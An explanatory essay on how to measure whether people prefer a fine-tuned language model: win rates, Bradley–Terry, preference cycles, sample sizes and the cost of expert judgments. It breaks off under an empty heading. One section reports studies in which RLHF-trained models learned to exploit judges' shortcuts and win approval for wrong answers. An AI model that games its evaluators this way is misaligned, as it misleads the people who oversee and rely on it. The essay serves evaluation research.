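# How to measure whether a fine-tuned model is preferred when the preference itself cannot be observed

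## What it means for one model to be preferred to another

Preference optimisation is a way of fine-tuning a language model on comparisons. A judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of answers that judges pick. Developers apply it late in building a chat assistant, after the model has learned to write fluently from a large body of text. The aim is a new model whose answers people prefer to the old model's.

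It is hard to find out whether training made people prefer the new model. When the answers are long proofs or programs, one careful comparison may take an expert an hour or more, and detecting a small improvement takes hundreds of comparisons. Evaluators therefore use substitutes, such as other models acting as judges or tests with known answers. To judge how good a substitute is, they have to know what it is meant to measure, and "people prefer the new model" can mean several things.

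### What training does with the comparisons

The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call reward learning and policy training. Developers first train a reward model, which gives any response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). For each recorded comparison, with winner y₁ and loser y₂, training reduces the loss

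−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser. In the second step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point, known as the reference model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model. It trains on the stored pairs, raising the probability of each winner relative to its loser, measured against the probabilities the reference model gave them. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) describes both methods.

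For an evaluator, the important fact about RLHF and DPO is that both optimize a stand-in for preference. RLHF trains the model to raise a learned score, and DPO trains it to fit a fixed set of old preference pairs. Either measure can improve while the model's answers get no better, so a falling training loss is weak evidence that the answers have improved.

### From two answers to two models

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses P(y ≻ y′ | x) to denote the preference for response y over response y′, given a prompt x. It suggests reading this as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. If 70 people in 100 would pick y, then P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 0.7 and P(y′ ≻ y | x) = 0.3, since the two probabilities always add up to one.

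A language model gives different answers on different occasions, so what one compares is two distributions over answers, which the field calls policies and writes π and π′. The preference between them is an average:

The probability that model π is preferred to model π′, written P(π ≻ π′), is the mean of P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that response y is preferred to response y′ for prompt x. The mean is taken over prompts x drawn from a stated distribution, with y drawn from π and y′ from π′.

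This is the win rate of π against π′, the probability that a randomly drawn judge picks π's answer when each model answers a randomly drawn prompt once. Munos and colleagues say that π is preferred to π′ when the win rate is at least one half. The preference margin, δ, is the win rate minus one half. A win rate of 0.55 is a margin of 0.05, and a margin of zero means that neither model is preferred. When we compare other models against one fixed model, the fixed model is called the anchor.

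*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives a reason to use this average rather than another summary. It sets two conditions for determining which evaluations a set of pairwise preferences can support without further assumptions.

Preference-consistency requires that, in the simplest case of one prompt and one fixed answer from each side, the evaluation score goes up when the probability of preferring the model's answer goes up. An evaluation that breaks this condition can score a model highly even if it only ever produces the worse answer.

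Prevalence-consistency requires a mixture's score to be the average of its components' scores, weighted by how often each occurs. If a model behaves like model 1 on 30% of occasions and like model 2 on the other 70%, its score must be 0.3 times model 1's score plus 0.7 times model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of anchors. Otherwise the evaluation gives too much weight to answers the model seldom produces, or to prompts and anchors other than the ones the evaluator chose.

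Any comparison of two models is a mixture of cases with one prompt and one answer from each model. Under the first condition, the score for each case is some increasing function h of the preference probability. Under the second, the total score is the weighted average of the scores for the cases. So the evaluation has to be the mean of h(P(y ≻ y₀ | x)) over prompts x, the model's answers y and the anchor's answers y₀. If h is the identity function, this is the ordinary win rate.

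The choice of h can change which model wins. Suppose that on nine prompts in ten 60% of judges prefer the new model's answer, and on the tenth only 1% do. The win rate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.54, so the new model wins. If h is instead the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the nine prompts contribute about +0.36 to the average and the tenth about −0.46, so the new model loses. Under an assumption discussed below, averaging reward-model scores is equivalent to using log-odds. A reward model could therefore fit every comparison perfectly and its average score could still rank the two models differently from the win rate. Which measure an evaluator should want depends on how much a rare disaster matters, which the theorem does not address.

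A win rate also covers only preferences between single answers. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points to qualities that show up only across many answers. If two models are asked for a random digit from 0 to 9, nobody has reason to prefer a 3 to a 5. A model that always replies 7 therefore has a win rate of exactly one half against a model that chooses evenly, although anyone who saw twenty replies from each would know which one was following the instruction. If variety or even-handedness is part of the goal, the judges have to compare groups of answers.

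### Why ranking old pairs is not enough

Ranking accuracy looks almost the same but takes much less work to measure, because it needs no new answers and no new judges. It is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the winner than to the loser in a dataset of pairs that people have already judged.

Ranking accuracy breaks prevalence-consistency, because the pairs in the file may be answers that the model would rarely write. For example, a prompt might have one good and one poor answer on file. Before training, the model writes the good answer 30% of the time, the poor one 40% of the time, and something passable the rest of the time. After training, it writes the good answer 2% of the time and the poor one 1% of the time, and it rambles the other 97%. Ranking accuracy on this pair has risen from 0 to 1, even though any reader would prefer the old model's output.

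Chen and colleagues saw a milder form of this in practice. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO and tracked its ranking accuracy and the win rate of its own answers, as judged by GPT-4. Both rose at first, but once the model had moved some way from its reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. They also found that well-known tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets, so low ranking accuracy does not show that tuning failed either. These models are small by present standards and the win rates came from a machine judge, but the argument from prevalence does not depend on model size.

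Ranking accuracy therefore has a narrower use. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, treats it as an estimate of a well-defined quantity, how often a model's ordering agrees with a reference ordering on a stated distribution of pairs. A claim based on it applies only to that distribution. Mathematics pairs and safety pairs define different targets, and accuracy on either does not predict what the model will write.

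### The Bradley–Terry assumption

The reward-model loss above contains an assumption about people, usually named after Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. It holds that every response has a hidden score, and that the difference between two scores fixes the preference probability:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ).

The Bradley–Terry model assumes more than that people's preferences are consistent. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, judges prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7. Consistency in the everyday sense requires only that they prefer A to C. Bradley–Terry requires that they do so with probability 0.778, because under the model the odds multiply. The odds are 1.5 to 1 for A over B and 2.33 to 1 for B over C, so they must be 3.5 to 1 for A over C, which is a probability of 3.5/4.5. If an evaluator measures 0.65 or 0.9 for A over C, the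 model's assumption is wrong, even though the judges' preferences are consistent in the everyday sense.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that, if the assumption does hold, whichever model has the highest possible win rate against one anchor also has it against every other. The result concerns only the best attainable model. Two models that both fall short of it can still change places when the anchor changes, even if every judgment obeys Bradley–Terry. Suppose a steady model always gives answers with a score of 0, and an erratic one gives answers scoring +3 half the time and −3 the other half. Head to head, they tie. Against a weak anchor whose answers all score −3, the steady model wins 95% of the time and the erratic one 75%. Against a strong anchor whose answers all score +3, the steady model wins 5% of the time and the erratic one 25%.

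### When preferences run in a circle

Without the assumption, majority preferences can even form a cycle, although every judge's own ranking is consistent. Suppose that a third of the judges are engineers, who rank three models A, B, C in that order. Another third are teachers, who rank them B, C, A, and the rest are lawyers, who rank them C, A, B. Engineers and lawyers both prefer A to B, engineers and teachers both prefer B to C, and teachers and lawyers both prefer C to A, so each of those preferences has a two-thirds majority. The win rates are as follows.

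| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Model B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Model C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Suppose B is the old model and A is the fine-tuned one, and A wins two thirds of its direct comparisons with B. A team that instead compares both with C, perhaps because C is the usual baseline, will find that A wins a third of its comparisons and B wins two thirds, and will conclude that fine-tuning made the model worse. Both measurements are correct, but each applies only to the pairs compared, and there is no fact about which of the three models is best.

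Condorcet described such cycles in voting in the eighteenth century. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) derives a theoretical lower bound on the probability of a cycle in human labelers' preferences. The bound approaches one as the number of candidate responses grows, and even with three responses the probability is not small. This result concerns individual responses, however, and averaging over many prompts can remove many of the cycles.

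The best evidence on whole models comes from machine judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo to compare 20 models on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. On individual instructions, they found cycles among three models in about 4% of cases when the models differed widely in strength, and in more than 8% when they were close, as a fine-tuned model and its predecessor usually are. They found no cycles between whole models, provided the judge saw every pair in both orders, but there were still small departures from Bradley–Terry. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus at a rate of 0.68, so Bradley–Terry predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus at 0.68, but the measured rate was 0.72.

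Small departures of this kind were enough to disturb the rankings. When Xu and colleagues let each of the 20 models serve as the anchor in turn, only 20% of the models held the same rank throughout. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, repeated the exercise with 22 newer models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. They compared each anchor's ranking with the one that human voters produced on the Chatbot Arena website, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With the DeepSeek-V3 model as judge, the figure ran from 0.32 with o3 as the anchor to 0.58 with Qwen3 32B. The o3 model was the strongest in the set, and that was the trouble: it beat every other model on roughly 500 of the prompts, and a prompt on which everybody loses says nothing about who is better than whom. (Arena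 voters bring their own prompts, so some of the distance from 1 has nothing to do with anchors.)

Random error alone may not explain a machine judge's cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open models on four tasks, which included comparing jokes and resolving moral dilemmas about a runaway car. The inconsistencies were larger than noise around any single ordering could produce, and they persisted when the wording and the order of the options were held fixed. A mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted the choices better than a single ordering did. Such mixtures can't be the whole explanation, since for Gemma 4 31B the fitted mixture shrank to one ordering on three of the four tasks. Still, asking a model judge the same question more often won't necessarily remove its cycles.

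One response to all this is to change the question. Munos and colleagues define the policy to aim for as the one whose worst win rate, over all possible opponents, is as high as possible:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, and one exists even when preferences form a cycle. In the table above, it is a model that answers like A, B or C with equal probability and scores exactly one half against each of them. The equilibrium is also less sensitive to changes in the mix of judges than a policy trained against a reward model. Munos and colleagues build a cycle from three groups of people and make one group slightly rarer than the others. Training against a reward model then yields a policy that always gives the same answer. If that group instead becomes slightly more common than the others, the policy switches to always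 giving a different answer, while the equilibrium moves only a little. These properties make the equilibrium attractive as a training goal, but it is harder to use as a measure because nobody can test a model against every possible opponent. Someone who wants to know whether a fine-tuned model improved on its predecessor can instead ask whether it is preferred to that predecessor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues likewise advise comparing models directly when there are three or fewer, or when a natural baseline exists.

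### Fixing the target

A win rate is therefore undefined until the evaluator has made several choices. These choices define the target preference relation, or target for short. The evaluator makes them by answering four questions.

- Whose preference? Practising specialists, paying customers and the general public may disagree. An average over all of them can also conceal the disagreement, since a win rate of one half may mean that everybody is indifferent or that two camps cancel out. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices alone cannot reveal which types of annotator are present; for that one needs rankings of three or more responses.
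- On which prompts? A sample of real traffic gives most of the weight to easy, common requests. A set of hard problems gives it to cases that few users ever meet.
- Against which model? The predecessor, a competitor's product and a standard baseline can each return a different verdict, as the cycle shows.
- With how much time and help? A judge may have two minutes or a day, and may or may not be free to run the code, look up the references or ask a colleague.

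The last choice gets the least attention, but it can reverse a verdict even when the models, the prompts and the judge stay the same. Suppose a fine-tuned model and its predecessor each write a program for each of 100 tasks. A judge with two minutes per pair reads both programs and prefers the new model's in 60 cases because they are tidier and better explained. In 20 of those 60, the new program contains a fault that appears only when someone runs it. A judge with an hour per pair runs every program, finds the faults, and prefers the predecessor's program in those 20 cases. The win rate drops from 0.60 to 0.40, and the margin drops from +0.10 to −0.10.

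Both numbers are valid, but measuring one and reporting it as the other is an error. If customers will only glance at the code, the two-minute preference describes what they will choose, though perhaps not what will serve them. If the code is going into a hospital's records system, the evaluator needs the one-hour preference.

### The target and the recorded label

Zhang and Ranganath describe preference data as having four ingredients: the prompts, the first model's answers, the second model's answers, and the rule that produces a preference between them. The evaluator can specify the first three, but the setting in which people make their judgments determines the fourth. Each label in a dataset therefore comes from a procedure with particular annotators, instructions, screen layout and rate of pay, and that procedure may not match the target.

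A label can differ from the target preference for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is chance, since another judge on another day might have picked the other answer. Collecting more labels reduces this error. The second is mismatch, as when the two-minute judge's labels are used to estimate what the hour-long judge would prefer. Ten thousand more two-minute labels would give a very precise estimate of the hurried win rate, 0.60, but bring the evaluator no closer to the hour-long win rate, 0.40. Model judges have mismatches of their own, such as favoring whichever answer comes first. Training can also widen the mismatch. Kaufmann and colleagues list among the disputed risks of RLHF that a model may learn to exploit errors in human judgment, and a model rewarded on two-minute labels could learn which faults a two-minute reader misses.

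How a dataset condenses its labels also matters. Chen and colleagues note that most preference datasets either use a single rater or publish only an aggregate, so the proportion of people who preferred each answer is lost. Neither a single vote for y nor a majority vote, which many teams regard as a way of cleaning up the data, means that P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1. Suppose 55% of judges prefer the new model's answer on 60 prompts out of 100, and only 20% prefer it on the other 40. The win rate is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.41, so the new model loses. But if a large panel judges each prompt and the dataset keeps only the majority's choice, the new model appears to win 60 to 40. An evaluator can compute both figures from the individual votes, but cannot recover the 0.41 from the majorities alone.

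## Why a direct human comparison takes weeks

Once an evaluator has chosen the judges, the prompts, the opponent and the conditions of judgment, the obvious way to find the win rate is to collect comparisons and count the wins. How long this takes depends on how many comparisons the evaluator needs and how long each one takes.

### How many comparisons a margin requires

Suppose judges compare a fine-tuned model with its predecessor once on each of n prompts, and the fine-tuned model wins a fraction p̂ of the comparisons. The standard error of p̂, the typical size of its chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true win rate. When p is near one half, this is about 1/(2√n). With 100 comparisons it is 0.05, so a model no better than its predecessor could easily win 55 of them.

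The usual test declares a difference when p̂ lies more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. If the models are equal, this happens 5% of the time, which is the test's significance level. The evaluator also wants a good chance of noticing a real difference. If the true margin is δ, then p̂ varies around 1/2 + δ, and it lands beyond the threshold 90% of the time if 1/2 + δ is itself 1.28 standard errors past the threshold. That 90% is the test's power. The margin must therefore equal 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors:

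δ = 3.24 × 1/(2√n), and so n = 3.24²/(4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ².

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recommends this formula for planning evaluations. A win rate of 60% is a margin of 0.10 and takes 263 comparisons to detect. A win rate of 56% takes 731, and 53% takes 2,922, because halving the margin quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

A study that is too small will usually find no significant difference, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the models are equal. If the true win rate is 56%, a team that stops at 200 comparisons will detect the difference only about 40% of the time. If the new model wins 104 of the 200, the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 59%, so the new model could be clearly worse than the old one or clearly better. Lee advises teams to report such a comparison as underpowered. To show that two models are equivalent, a team has to state beforehand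 how large a difference it would ignore, then collect enough comparisons to rule out anything larger. If the models are equal and the team would ignore three points either way, this takes about 3,000 comparisons at 90% power.

Small studies can also overstate the improvements they detect. With 200 comparisons, a measured win rate must be at least 57% to count as a significant improvement, so a team whose model truly wins 56% of the time will either miss the improvement or overstate it.

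The formula applies to direct comparisons. If a team compares each model with a common anchor, such as work by a human professional, it has to estimate two win rates, each with its own chance error, and subtract one from the other. Detecting a six-point difference then takes about 1,460 comparisons per model, which in total is four times as many as a direct comparison needs. Using the same prompts for both models reduces the number needed somewhat, because a prompt that is hard for one model is often hard for the other.

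### How close real models are

Lee applied the formula to human votes from Chatbot Arena and from MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts and explicit grading criteria. The Arena data covered 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each, not counting ties, and the MT-Bench data covered 15 pairs. Most of these comparisons were easy, since about 30 votes are enough to detect the median margin, which was 0.321 in Arena and 0.285 in MT-Bench.

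But a fine-tuned model and its predecessor are usually much closer than two models from a public leaderboard, so the low end of the range of margins is a better guide. At the tenth percentile, the margin was 0.082 in Arena, which requires 395 votes, and 0.047 in MT-Bench, which requires 1,175. Six of the 34 Arena pairs and three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs had a margin of 0.10 or less. Among those close pairs, the median margin required about 500 votes in Arena and 1,900 in MT-Bench.

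These figures are rough because there are so few close pairs. Lee's 95% interval for the tenth percentile in Arena runs from 0.057 to 0.186, which corresponds to a range from about 810 votes down to 76. It is clearer that close pairs exist than how common they are. Pairs that looked close after 50 votes were still close after 200, so they did not look close just because voting had stopped too early.

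Margins between models can stay small even when judges have better ways to check the outputs. In BigCodeArena, where voters can run the programs they compare, 27 of 66 pairs had a margin of 0.10 or less. But Lee included pairs with as few as ten decisive votes, and with ten votes chance alone can easily move a margin by 0.15.

### Whether better prompts can save judgments

An evaluator who chooses prompts carefully may need fewer than 731 comparisons if the improvement is concentrated in certain types of request. Suppose fine-tuning helped with only one type, which makes up a fifth of the traffic. The new model wins 80% of comparisons on that type and half of the comparisons on everything else. The overall win rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56, and detecting the improvement across all traffic takes 731 comparisons. On the affected type alone, the win rate is 30 percentage points above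 50%, so about 30 comparisons are enough. If fine-tuning had instead raised the win rate to 56% on every type, no selection of prompts would reduce the number of comparisons needed.

Lee calls the signal diffuse when, as in the last case, all types of prompt are about equally informative. Lee proves that in these cases no way of distributing judgments does substantially better than proportional allocation, in which each type of prompt receives judgments according to its share of the target distribution. In the proof, an adversary sees how the evaluator has distributed the judgments and then places the whole difference between the models in the type with the fewest judgments relative to its share. Under proportional allocation, no type has fewer judgments relative to its share than any other.

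An evaluator who suspects that the difference is concentrated in certain types of prompt can use some of the judgments to look for them. Lee tested a scheme that collects a few judgments on every type of prompt, then uses the rest on the types with the largest measured margins. In a replay of existing Arena votes, this did not improve detection on average and sometimes made it worse, because a few votes per type were too noisy to show where the difference lay. In MT-Bench, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%, with most of the gain in a few pairs.

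The scheme has another drawback when the goal is to learn which model people prefer overall. It selects types of prompt on which the models differ in either direction, so a clear result on those types does not show which model people prefer across all types. Extra sampling of one type also does little to make the estimate of the overall win rate more precise, because votes are about equally noisy on every type unless one model almost always wins.

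Lee is more optimistic about curated prompts and concludes that curation makes differences between models easier to detect. Lee's evidence is that, among pairs of models that appear in both datasets, the variance of results from prompt to prompt was about 1.5 times as high in Arena as in MT-Bench. This evidence is weaker than it looks because almost every Arena prompt has only one vote for a given pair of models, so its measured win rate is either 0 or 1, and all of the voters' random error counts as variation between prompts. MT-Bench has several votes per prompt, which averages out some of that error. Lee also writes that curated benchmarks produce larger margins, but the MT-Bench margins were smaller than the Arena ones at both the median and the tenth percentile.

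The safer reason to curate, as in the example above, is to leave out prompts on which nobody expects a difference, which an evaluator can do if they know what the training was meant to improve. The result then holds only for the prompts that remain. A team that measures an 80% preference for the new model on the affected fifth of its traffic cannot report that its customers prefer it 80% of the time, because the figure across all their requests is 56%.

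### From comparisons to weeks

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how OpenAI graded models on tasks contributed by professionals in 44 occupations. The 220 tasks that OpenAI released would take a professional nearly seven hours each on average. The graders worked in the relevant occupation. They received the request and its reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they compared with a human professional's. Each comparison took over an hour on average. When an expert graded a task for the first time it took 109 minutes, at a cost of $86 if we value the time at the median wage for the occupation. (Removing the labels did not fully hide where the work came from, since xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.)

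If experts judged each of the 220 tasks once, they could detect a margin of √(2.63/220) ≈ 0.11, which is a win rate of 61%. OpenAI's headline results used 1,980 comparisons per model, because each model produced three answers per task and three experts graded each answer. These give less information than 1,980 independent comparisons, because experts who look at the same pair of answers tend to make the same choice. Patwardhan and colleagues put the agreement between experts at 71%, counting half when one expert declared a tie and the other did not. If we ignore ties and assume a win rate near one half, three votes on one pair give about as much information as 1.6 votes on separate pairs. An evaluator with plenty of prompts therefore learns more from a new prompt than from a second judgment on an old one, but needs a few second judgments to find out how much the experts agree.

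Suppose ten experts can each give a study 20 hours a week, for a total of 200 hours a week. The table shows how long they would need if each comparison took one hour, and if each took 109 minutes, the time for a first review in GDPval.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Weeks at 1 hour each | Weeks at 109 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 263 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 56% | 731 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| 53% | 2,922 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
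| 52% | 6,575 | 32.9 | 59.7 |

At $86 per comparison, the study of a 56% win rate costs about $63,000, and the study of a 53% win rate costs about $250,000. Patwardhan and colleagues note that median wages probably understate what their experts' time is worth.

The table assumes a 5% significance level, 90% power, no ties and independent judgments. It also assumes that every expert can judge every prompt, and it leaves out the time needed to recruit and train them. Most of these assumptions are optimistic. When two models were close in Lee's Arena data, about 21% of votes were ties. At that rate, collecting 731 decisive votes takes roughly 930 comparisons, which adds a week.

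Independence is a bigger problem when a few experts do all the judging, because their tastes differ. Suppose their personal win rates for the new model have a standard deviation of five points, so that one expert would choose it 51% of the time and another 61%. For the result to hold for experts in general, ten experts would then need to make about 2,700 comparisons in total instead of 731. More judgments measure each expert's taste more precisely, but they don't reduce the error from sampling only ten experts. If the standard deviation were six points, no number of comparisons from ten experts would be enough. With forty experts and a standard deviation of five points, fewer than 900 comparisons in total would be enough.

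Using more experts would also shorten the study, since a hundred of them could complete 731 comparisons in half a week. But the total hours would stay the same, and for specialised work there may not be a hundred qualified people available. A study that covers GDPval's 44 occupations needs graders from each occupation.

We calculated all these durations rather than taking them from any laboratory's schedule, but we can compare them with how often new models appear. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert points out that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026. Their headline benchmark scores differed only slightly and did not settle which one to use. Lambert says laboratories still have people choose between models' answers to assess what benchmarks cannot measure.

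During development, one such study is seldom enough. A team choosing among five training recipes, each of which wins 56% of comparisons against the current model, needs five studies, or about 18 weeks with the same ten experts. By then the team may need to compare against a different model. Frontier tasks also keep getting longer, as Lambert also notes, so one hour per comparison is likely to become less realistic.

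### Judges who disagree, and judges who have no view

Suppose a team does spend the weeks and collects the labels. They may still not give the win rate the team wanted.

Judges can disagree without either being wrong. If two accountants prefer different reports because one values brevity and the other completeness, the win rate should reflect both preferences. But judges can also disagree because they missed something or understood the task differently. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which a grader had preferred the human's work to that of OpenAI's GPT-5 and showed them to other experts in the same occupation. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better. Finding out how many of these reversals came from taste and how many from oversight requires the experts' written reasons.

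An early OpenAI study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), asked people to pick the best of four short texts. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Since the researchers had written the instructions, the gap suggests that the labelers were applying a slightly different standard from the one the researchers intended.

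A judge may also have no settled preference. Survey researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question a non-attitude. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in two datasets of human ratings by checking whether the same person gave similar scores to the same or similar content. In the PRISM dataset, scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, scores for differently worded versions of the same request differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. One annotator gave a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

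Random votes favor neither model, but they shrink the measured margin. Suppose judges choose at random on a fifth of the comparisons and prefer the new model in 57.5% of the rest. Its overall win rate is then 56%, and the number of comparisons needed rises from 468 to 731. An evaluator can detect random voting by repeating some comparisons, because a judge who chooses at random on a fifth of the pairs will contradict their earlier choice on about a tenth of all repeated pairs.

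Inconsistent annotators do more damage when their ratings are skewed in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They could not predict from people's demographics or politics who would be inconsistent, so an evaluator cannot screen for it when recruiting. They also leave open whether removing these annotators would lead to better models.

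It is unclear how far this applies to comparisons of two answers. Both datasets consist of scores, and Ziegler and colleagues had turned to comparisons partly because people found it hard to score consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But a fine-tuned model and its predecessor often produce answers of nearly equal quality, and judges are least likely to have a firm view when comparing those.

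### When wrong answers win votes

Training can also make the labels misleading, because it may teach a model to exploit its judges' errors. If the same people then evaluate the model, the errors that shaped its training also make it look better in the evaluation.

Ziegler and colleagues described this danger in 2019. They trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to summarise articles, using 60,000 comparisons by hired labelers. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the article. The labelers preferred its summaries to ones written by people, perhaps because some of them used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who had labeled its training data. A high win rate would show that the model had learned what those people choose, but not that they chose for the right reasons.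 Using separate judges for the evaluation is the obvious precaution, but it only helps if they do not take the same shortcuts.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) later tested whether training a model can make people worse at spotting its errors. They trained one small model to answer questions about a long text and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Judges had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, or ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after the models were trained, depending on the task and the reward, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted 30% of the incorrect programs before training and 48% afterwards. For the reading questions,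 the figure rose from 41% to 65% under one reward model and from 47% to 70% under another. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they were not accepting more incorrect programs out of laziness.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on what caused the effect after examining the experiment's code. For the reading task, the code had cut the texts so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in 86–88% of cases, and the reward model never saw the text at all. Training could therefore reward an argument for being plausible but not for being correct. When they repeated the training for one of the two reading setups with a newer model, the full texts and room for the model to reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%,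 and they no longer saw the reward go up while accuracy went down. The programming task had a milder version of the fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the experiment with human judges, and they do not dispute that training on human approval can give a model an incentive to mislead. Their criticism concerns why the models became persuasive, and it does not contradict the observation that judges with a few minutes each accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. It is still unclear how often ordinary training, in which the model can earn reward by being right, produces such a model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the evaluators' top rating, but misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and true statements that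 leave a false impression.

If the new model's mistakes are harder to spot than the old model's, collecting more comparisons from hurried judges will not correct the result. Giving judges more time helps only if they use it to check the answers, and it makes each comparison more expensive.

### Running a pilot first

A pilot of a few dozen comparisons can show whether a full study is feasible and whether its labels would be worth collecting. Lee suggests collecting 30 to 100 decisive judgments, estimating the margin from them and using that estimate in the sample-size formula. In one of Lee's examples, a pilot of 50 judgments gives a win rate of 56%, which implies that the full study needs 731 judgments.

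A pilot of 50 judgments is too small to estimate the margin well enough to set the number of comparisons, because the 95% interval around 56% runs from 42% to 70%. If the true win rate were 70%, 66 comparisons would be enough, but at 42% the new model would be worse than the old one. It is safer to base the margin on the decision the team has to make. If a team would release the new model only for a win rate of at least 55%, it should plan to detect a margin of 0.05, which takes about 1,050 decisive comparisons. It should use the pilot to find out how much work those comparisons will be and how far to trust them.

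1. Before collecting anything, write down the judges, prompts, opponent and time limit, and the smallest margin that would change the decision.
2. Draw 60 to 100 prompts at random from the target distribution. Recruit judges who did not label the training data, remove the models' names and randomise which answer comes first.
3. Allow ties, record how long each comparison takes, and ask for a sentence or two of reasons.
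4. Give some comparisons to a second judge. A few days later, give each judge some of their own comparisons again, with the two answers in the opposite order.
5. For part of the sample, have someone check the answers thoroughly, for instance by running the code or following up the references. Count how many errors the judges missed, separately for each model.

Suppose a pilot of 80 comparisons takes 75 minutes per comparison, and 20% of the comparisons are ties. Detecting a margin of 0.05 will then take about 1,310 comparisons and 1,640 hours, or a little over eight weeks for the ten experts. The pilot takes them half a week and will occasionally settle the question. For example, if the new model wins 48 of the 64 comparisons that aren't ties, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

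If the decision can wait eight weeks, and the judges mostly repeated their own choices and caught the errors, the team should run the full study with the number of comparisons fixed in advance. When neither model is actually preferred, a team that tests after every batch and stops at the first significant result will report a preference far more than 5% of the time.

If eight weeks is too long, the team can keep only the prompts that the training was meant to improve, or settle for detecting a margin of 0.10, which takes about two weeks in this example. A null result would then not rule out a real improvement of several points, so the larger margin makes sense only if an improvement of that size would not change the decision.

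If the judges often contradicted themselves, or missed more errors in the new model's answers than in the old one's, the team should give them more time, better tools or clearer instructions and run another pilot before scaling up the study. The new pilot will probably show a higher cost per comparison. If the team can't afford this, or the answer would come too late to be useful, it has to turn to proxy experiments. The pilot's comparisons will still give the team a small set of expert labels for checking whether a proxy's results match the experts' choices.

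## Using model judges in place of people

If experts would take too long, a team can ask a language model to make the comparisons instead. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They showed GPT-4 pairs of answers from six chat models to 80 questions, asked which answer in each pair was better, and compared its choices with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time on the opening questions, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

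This gives the judge's win rate. It doesn't measure whether experts would pick the same answers, which is hard to determine for a fine-tuned model.

### Running the comparison

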